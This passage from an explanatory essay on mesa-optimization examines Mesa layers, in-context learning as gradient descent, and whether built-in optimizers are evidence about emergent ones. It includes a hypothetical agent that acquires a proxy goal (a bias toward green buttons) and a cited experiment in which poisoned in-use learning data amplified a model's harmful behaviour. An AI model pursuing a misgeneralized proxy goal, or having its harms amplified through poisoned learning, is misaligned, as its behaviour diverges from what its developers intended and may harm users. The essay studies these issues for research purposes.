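Reward changes this, because a network can't earn much reward without connecting actions to their results. In in-context reinforcement learning, the input records what an agent has seen and done and what reward it received, often over several attempts at a task. The agent's choices improve as this record grows, even though the trained weights stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues cite an early example, a paper by Duan and colleagues whose title calls this "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning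 is the training of the network's weights, and the fast learning happens inside the network as it acts.

A Mesa layer could be part of such an agent without any change to its formula. For example, an agent might choose between two buttons. The key is (1, 0) for pressing left and (0, 1) for pressing right, and the value is the reward. The agent has pressed left three times for no reward and right once for a reward of 1. With a regularizer of 1, the fitted map is (0, 0.5), so the layer predicts a reward of 0 for left and 0.5 for right. If later layers pick the button with the higher prediction, the agent presses right.

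The Mesa layer in this agent still only minimizes squared error, but the agent as a whole uses what the layer has learned to choose actions for their expected results. Even the most constrained design in the table can therefore supply the knowledge that a goal-directed network acts on, so the layer's own freedom is not the most important factor.

The agent could also have the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training tends to build in proxy goals because they save the learner work. In their example, evolution makes stubbed toes hurt. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would need to do much more reasoning, working out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

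Suppose that in most of the agent's training tasks, the rewarding button was green. Training might then lead later layers to add a fixed bonus of 0.6 for green buttons. In a new task where the left button is green but only the right one gives reward, left scores 0.6 and right scores 0.5, so the agent presses left. One more press on the right would raise that prediction to 0.67 and correct the mistake, but the bonus keeps the agent from pressing it, so the Mesa layer never gets that data. The Mesa layer's predictions are reasonable throughout, and the unintended preference is in the later layers that use them.

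This example is hypothetical. Von Oswald and colleagues trained Mesa layers to predict sequences and text, not to earn rewards. Some evidence comes from ordinary language models that update their weights on rewards while in use. One method rewards the model for answers that agree with the majority of its own answers, as a proxy for being right. If six answers out of ten share the same mistake, the model is rewarded for making it. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Khattar and colleagues (2026) in which mixing harmful requests into the material for this kind of learning amplified the model's harmful behaviour. Here too the evidence is about tendencies the model already had, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on a network with built-in optimizers.

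## Whether studies of these layers are evidence about emergent mesa-optimizers

Even if built-in optimizers bring risks of their own, they might be worth studying for what they teach us about optimizers that arise by themselves. The Mesa layer itself grew out of a search for such optimizers in ordinary transformers. People could draw four conclusions from work of this kind:

- Training can produce an optimizer inside an ordinary network.
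- If a built-in least-squares layer improves a network, ordinary networks were probably doing something like least squares already.
- A network with a known optimizer is a good place to test tools for finding unknown ones.
- The objectives of built-in optimizers tell us which objectives training would give an emergent one.

Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### An optimizer in ordinary transformers

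The evidence that training can produce an optimizer comes from networks without Mesa layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained these networks on sequences from simulated systems. In the simplest systems, a hidden matrix turns each vector into the next, and every sequence has a new matrix. In harder ones, the trained network receives only part of the system's state, or the system passes its state through a small neural network at every step.

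The smallest network was one layer of linear attention. The researchers gave it each element already joined to the previous one, so it didn't have to learn to form pairs. After training, its error matched that of a single gradient step on the squared error, taken with the best step size and starting weights. Its matrices had almost exactly the predicted form.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a linear attention layer takes a gradient step on some loss whatever its weights are. Training only had to make that step useful, which it did by making the previous element the key and the current one both the value and the query. Much as in a MesaNet, the optimizer was built into the architecture, and training determined the content of its objective.

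Deeper networks are better evidence, since no single linear attention layer can solve a least-squares problem. In theory, a stack of layers could do it by improving the corrected query $x$ a little at a time:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\big(q - (H+\Lambda)x\big).$$

In the running example, $H+\Lambda$ is 6, $q$ is 3 and $G$ is 10. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.1$, one correction gives an output of 3.0, three give 4.68 and six give 4.98. A Mesa layer would give 5.0 at once.

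Von Oswald and colleagues simplified the weights of trained six-layer networks, describing each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200. When they averaged these simplified weights with the trained ones, the network worked almost as well as before. This shows that training found a compact algorithm, but not which one, because they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimizer.

To find out, they trained linear probes on each layer's activations, some to predict the next element of the sequence and others to predict the corrected query. Both did better in deeper layers and with more context. The improvement in predicting the next element is weak evidence, because later layers of any working network should be closer to the answer. The improvement in predicting the corrected query is stronger evidence, since a network has little reason to compute it unless it is solving a problem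 like least squares. Still, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The Sokoban studies tested whether the agent used the information by changing the activations and watching what the agent did.

### From linear attention to softmax

The same paper tested complete transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, on unpaired elements. Their first attention layer learned to join neighbouring elements. To test whether the later layers behaved like linear attention, the researchers trained a linear layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, then swapped it in. When the vectors had enough entries, the swap made little difference from the second layer onwards. It mattered in the first layer, where the sharp focus of softmax helps with copying.

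Von Oswald and colleagues then compared how prediction error fell as the context grew. A three-layer transformer closely matched three steps of their theoretical method, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven. The match is more impressive because they had tuned the method's settings to minimize its own error, rather than to imitate the transformer. With only three layers or steps, both still had room to improve, so their error curves weren't similar just because both were near-perfect predictors.

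To match the transformers on the harder sequences, the researchers had to give the method several past elements at once when part of the state was hidden, and the system's true nonlinear transformation when the system was nonlinear. They proposed that a transformer's early layers learn to prepare such inputs and its later layers fit a linear model to them. Probes supported this by recovering the transformed state from early layers.

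The main rival explanation is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds earlier elements similar to the current one and returns what followed them. This retrieval doesn't require fitting a model. It works poorly for vectors with many entries because close matches become rare. The error of a least-squares fit, by contrast, hardly depends on the number of entries if the amount of data grows in proportion to it. Retrieval should be much more useful in ordinary text, where words repeat exactly.

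These experiments are good evidence that training can produce an optimizer. But the tasks strongly favored one, because least squares is the statistically best method for the simplest task and, with the right inputs, works for the others. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs" and say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

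### When training arrives at gradient descent

A transformer may be able to run gradient descent even if training never leads it to do so. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this mathematically for one layer of linear attention. The sequences follow the rule $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ without noise, where $W$ rotates each complex coordinate separately without changing its magnitude.

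They proved that training leads to exactly one gradient step on the squared error if the starting vectors have a suitable distribution. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as normally distributed ones, are enough. The proof also assumes that the relevant weight matrices start as multiples of the identity and the others start at zero, which is already close to the final form. In simulations from random starting weights, the layer ended up with a similar form but a different step size for each coordinate.

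Even when the theorem applies, the resulting optimizer can be poor. Suppose a coordinate has starting value $x$. After a long context, the layer predicts $cx^2$ times the right answer, where $c$ is the step size that training has chosen. The size of the error is therefore $|x - cx^3|$, and the average squared error is lowest when

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}.$$

For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, $c = 3\sigma^4/(15\sigma^6) = 1/(5\sigma^2)$. The average of $cx^2$ is then $1/5$, so the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. With $\sigma = 1$, the prediction is 20% of the correct value for a coordinate that starts at 1, 80% for one that starts at 2, and 180% for one that starts at 3. Training keeps the step size small because overshooting on the few large values would greatly increase the loss.

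A longer sequence doesn't help the linear attention layer, whereas a Mesa layer with a small regularizer could recover $W$ almost exactly from it. The linear attention layer does succeed if each starting vector has a single nonzero entry of fixed size, because one step size then suits every sequence. Zheng and colleagues suggest that deeper or more complex networks could succeed in other cases too.

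They also proved that training does not lead to plain gradient descent when every sequence starts from the same vector of ones. In their simulations, the trained layer did something like preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. So even in a one-layer network, whether training produces an optimizer, which one it produces, and how well it works all depend on the data. Language models are also trained to predict the next token, but that alone is not enough reason to assume they contain the same optimizer.

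### Whether language models learn this way

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that researchers had mixed up two claims. One is that some set of weights lets a transformer run gradient descent on a particular task. The other is that language models trained on ordinary text learn in context by gradient descent. The 2022 experiments support only the first, weaker claim, because each network was trained and tested on the same kind of regression problem. The 2023 experiments come somewhat closer to supporting the second, since the networks were trained on sequence prediction, but predicting each training sequence still amounted to solving a regression problem.

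Some alignment researchers had a related complaint, that language models use examples in a prompt differently from models trained on regression problems. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with "Germany", a language model has already learned in training that the answer is Berlin, and the examples only indicate which question to answer. In a regression problem, the question is clear and the answer has to come from the examples. The researchers also noted that the 2022 match with gradient descent was exact for a single linear layer but only approximate with softmax, and that deeper networks matched only a modified version with extra adjustable settings.

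The same critics were harsher about a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which claimed that GPT models secretly perform gradient descent. The paper rewrote attention as a starting matrix plus an update, but any linear attention layer can be rewritten this way, so this can't show that a model is optimizing anything. The paper also found that these updates resembled fine-tuning updates more than random updates did. But two changes that improve a model's answers would probably resemble each other more than either would resemble a random change, whatever produced them.

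Shen and colleagues looked for gradient descent in the language model LLaMa-7B. With the hand-built weights from 2022, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero, and LLaMa's matrices are much less sparse. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because a network can do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where most of those entries are no longer zero.

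The order of the examples is a better test of whether in-context learning works like gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa eight examples in ten different orders and found that its predictions varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with order-sensitive versions of gradient descent.

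But some inner optimizers are sensitive to order. Suppose a Mesa layer with a regularizer of 1 receives key 1 with value 2, then key 1 with value 4. Without forgetting, its output for query 3 is 6.0 in either order. With a forget gate of 0.5, the output is 6.0 in the order above but 4.8 if the value 4 comes first. LLaMa's sensitivity to order therefore rules out an inner learner that treats all examples alike, but not one that gives recent examples more weight.

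Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, using four sets of classification problems. Two in-context runs with the examples in different orders shared more of their ten most likely next words than an in-context run and a fine-tuned model did. In-context learning was also usually more accurate than fine-tuning. On news classification, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

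These results count against the idea that examples in a prompt work like fine-tuning. They count less against the kind of inner learner proposed in 2023, which trains a small model in the activations without changing the network's weights. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate such a learner by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, but they couldn't search everywhere an inner model might be. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

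*Learning without training* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether in-context learning is real learning or just steers a model towards a task it already knows. One argument for steering is that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones often does little harm to performance. By contrast, swapping the two values in the running example, so that key 1 goes with 4 and key 2 with 2, lowers a Mesa layer's output from 5.0 to 4.0. Other researchers think that models do learn from their examples if their training data were diverse enough. Both views could be right, since a model might recognize familiar tasks and learn unfamiliar ones.

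*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of large language models, also calls the mechanism an open question, and good performance alone won't answer it. *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, an unfinished blog post, describes prompting Llama-3 8B with sets of 25 examples of a nonlinear formula. On about half of the prompts, the model reportedly did better than all the standard regression methods tried, and on the others it did about as well as nearest neighbours, which averages the most similar examples. The post suggests that nonlinear regression requires step-by-step optimization, so the model may contain an optimizer, but nearest neighbours handles nonlinear problems without optimizing anything.

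### Why a better layer would help anyway

Von Oswald and colleagues used the Mesa layer as another test of their theory, which implied that an exact least-squares layer should improve a transformer. As predicted, a hybrid of one softmax layer and one Mesa layer outperformed seven-layer softmax transformers. When given ready-made pairs, a single Mesa layer slightly outperformed six layers of linear attention.

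A least-squares layer should help on a least-squares problem whatever the original network was doing, so we can't tell from the improvement how that network worked. Even if the original transformers were retrieving similar examples, an exact solver would still have been an improvement.

We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose we start out thinking it 50% likely that ordinary transformers do least squares internally. If they do, we expect the Mesa layer to help with probability 0.9. If they don't, we still expect it to help with probability 0.6, because it suits the task. After seeing it help, the probability that transformers do least squares is

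$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

With the same numbers, a failed prediction would have changed the probability more, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2, so the prediction did test the theory to some extent. But its success adds little to the evidence from the probes and error curves.

Networks made only of Mesa layers usually did worse than those that started with softmax attention. This is more specific evidence for the theory, because we would expect it if a network first has to copy neighbouring elements into pairs, which softmax does well, and then fit a model to them.

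A sharper test would be to replace the later layers of a trained transformer with a Mesa layer and leave the remaining weights alone. The new layer would have to accept inputs in the same form as the old layers did and return outputs that the rest of the network could use. If we thought the replacement had a 0.8 probability of working when the transformer does least squares and 0.1 when it doesn't, success would raise our probability that it does from 0.5 to 0.89. The experiment that replaced softmax layers with linear layers was similar, but it tested whether the layers were linear, not whether they solved a least-squares problem.

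### What the language results add

Language is a harder test of the substitution argument because nobody knows in advance that least squares is the right method for it. In the 2025 *MesaNet* paper, von Oswald and colleagues trained models with about 140 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. They compared the Mesa layer with softmax attention and several recurrent layers, keeping the rest of the network and the order of the training data the same. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

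On average, the largest MesaNet predicted text about as well as the transformer. On tests of particular abilities, the billion-parameter models scored as follows, in percent:

| Test | MesaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a long context | 45.0 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning that needs little context | 50.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| Recalling facts from a passage | 41.8 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
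| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The short-context reasoning tests are little use for judging any of these layers, because a transformer that could see only the last four tokens scored 49.6%. The Mesa layer's best result was on unscrambling words. That task also looks the most like learning from examples, so an inner learner that fits its context well might help there. But the transformer did better on translation, which also came with examples in the prompt.

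The recall deficit is a problem for any strong version of the substitution argument. If softmax attention were only a rough approximation to least squares, replacing it with the exact solution shouldn't lower recall by more than ten percentage points. A transformer restricted to the most recent 1,024 tokens scored 40.8%, almost as much as the MesaNet. This suggests that recall benefits greatly from looking up earlier tokens individually, which the Mesa layer can't do.

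Averaging prediction quality over a text also hides a difference between its early and late parts. Von Oswald and colleagues found that MesaNet predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 500 tokens and worse later on. A least-squares learner should benefit from more data, so if the transformer were using a cruder version of the same method, we might expect MesaNet to keep its lead. Instead, the transformer gains more from a long context, which may be because its memory grows with the text. This result doesn't rule out that some of the transformer's heads do something like least squares.

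The comparison also changes more of the network than the original argument requires. The successful network of 2023 kept one softmax layer to form the pairs, but MesaNet replaces every softmax layer with a Mesa layer. The hybrid in the main language comparison combines Mesa layers with Hawk, a different recurrent layer. It had slightly lower average perplexity than the transformer, but it too was much worse at recall. A language model that kept softmax attention in some layers would be a closer test of the argument.

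The results show that exact fitting is useful in language modelling, and the experiments with fewer solver steps also suggest this. That is a reason to build Mesa layers, but only slight evidence that ordinary language models had already learned exact fitting.

### Networks with a known answer

Built-in optimizers are more clearly useful for testing interpretability tools. We can check a probe's findings in a MesaNet because we know which layers contain a solver and can calculate the corrected query at every token. When a probe seems to find an optimizer in an ordinary transformer, we have no known answer to compare it with.

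A good test would also need networks without an optimizer, to measure how often a tool falsely detects one. The Mesa layer can serve as this comparison because it becomes gated linear attention when it runs no solver steps. Researchers could train one group of networks with 30 solver steps and another with none, hide which is which, and test whether the tool can tell them apart. If it flagged 90% of the networks with solvers but also 60% of those without, a positive result would be as weak as the evidence in the Bayesian example.

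Such a test might expose problems with the probes for the corrected query. Suppose a context contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the regularizer is 1. The matrix $H+\Lambda$ is twice the identity, so the corrected query is half the original query, and a probe could find it even in a network that never solved anything. In the earlier example with overlapping keys, the query (1, 0) becomes (0.4, −0.2), which isn't a rescaled version of the original. A fair test should therefore use many contexts with overlapping keys.

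Finding a solver inside one labelled layer is much easier than finding one that training has spread over several. Researchers could make the task more realistic by training a stack of ordinary attention layers to reproduce a Mesa layer's outputs. They would know what the stack computes on the data they used, but would have to find out how.

A tool that failed even on a plain Mesa layer would deserve little trust elsewhere. Success would be weaker evidence, because a tool that detects least squares may not detect planning. TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search, would be a better stand-in for the agent in the maze with the red doors. The Sokoban agents are even better for studying planning that emerged in training, now that researchers understand much of how they work.

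### What a designed objective says about goals

Studies of built-in optimizers provide the least evidence about goals, because a Mesa layer minimizes squared error both before and after training. To learn which objectives training favours, we need cases where it could have favoured something else, as in the maze with the red doors. Even if every MesaNet behaved perfectly, that would not help us predict which target the agent in the maze would adopt.

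Training determines the keys and values, so researchers could study them to learn which prediction problems are useful for modelling text and perhaps how these differ between layers. But the only options are prediction problems, so the results wouldn't show whether training would favor an optimizer that pursues outcomes in the world.

The transformers of 2023 are more informative, because training did select their inner objective. That objective was the squared error in predicting the next element, the same kind of loss that the researchers used for training. This match is only weak evidence that emergent optimizers inherit the base objective, because on these tasks fitting the earlier elements was also the best way to predict the next one, so no other inner objective would have achieved a lower training loss. The match also depended on the data, as the false pairs in the regression test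 showed.

Training gave Zheng and colleagues' layer a step size that produced, on average, a fifth of the right answer, because that step size minimized the average loss over all the training sequences. The more general lesson is that training selects an inner optimizer for its effect on the base objective, not for how well it solves the inner problem. A Mesa layer would not show this difference, because its designers made it solve the inner problem whether or not that lowers the base loss.

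In language models, an objective may also come from the prompt. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that list earlier answers with their scores. They show that attention can be set up to weight examples by reward, much as a standard reinforcement learning method does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In tests on several language models, the outputs shifted towards the high-scoring examples, and the models gave more attention to examples with higher scores.

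This is closer to pursuing a goal than linear regression is, but the person who writes the prompt chooses the scores, so the model's behaviour wouldn't show whether it also has an objective of its own. The model could just be copying the style of the answers marked as good.

To get evidence about goals, researchers would have to train networks on tasks that several goals fit equally well, then test them in situations where those goals lead to different actions. They could include Mesa layers in some networks to see whether the layers change the outcome. But they would have to look for the goal in how the whole network chooses its actions, because the layer's own objective would be the same in every case.
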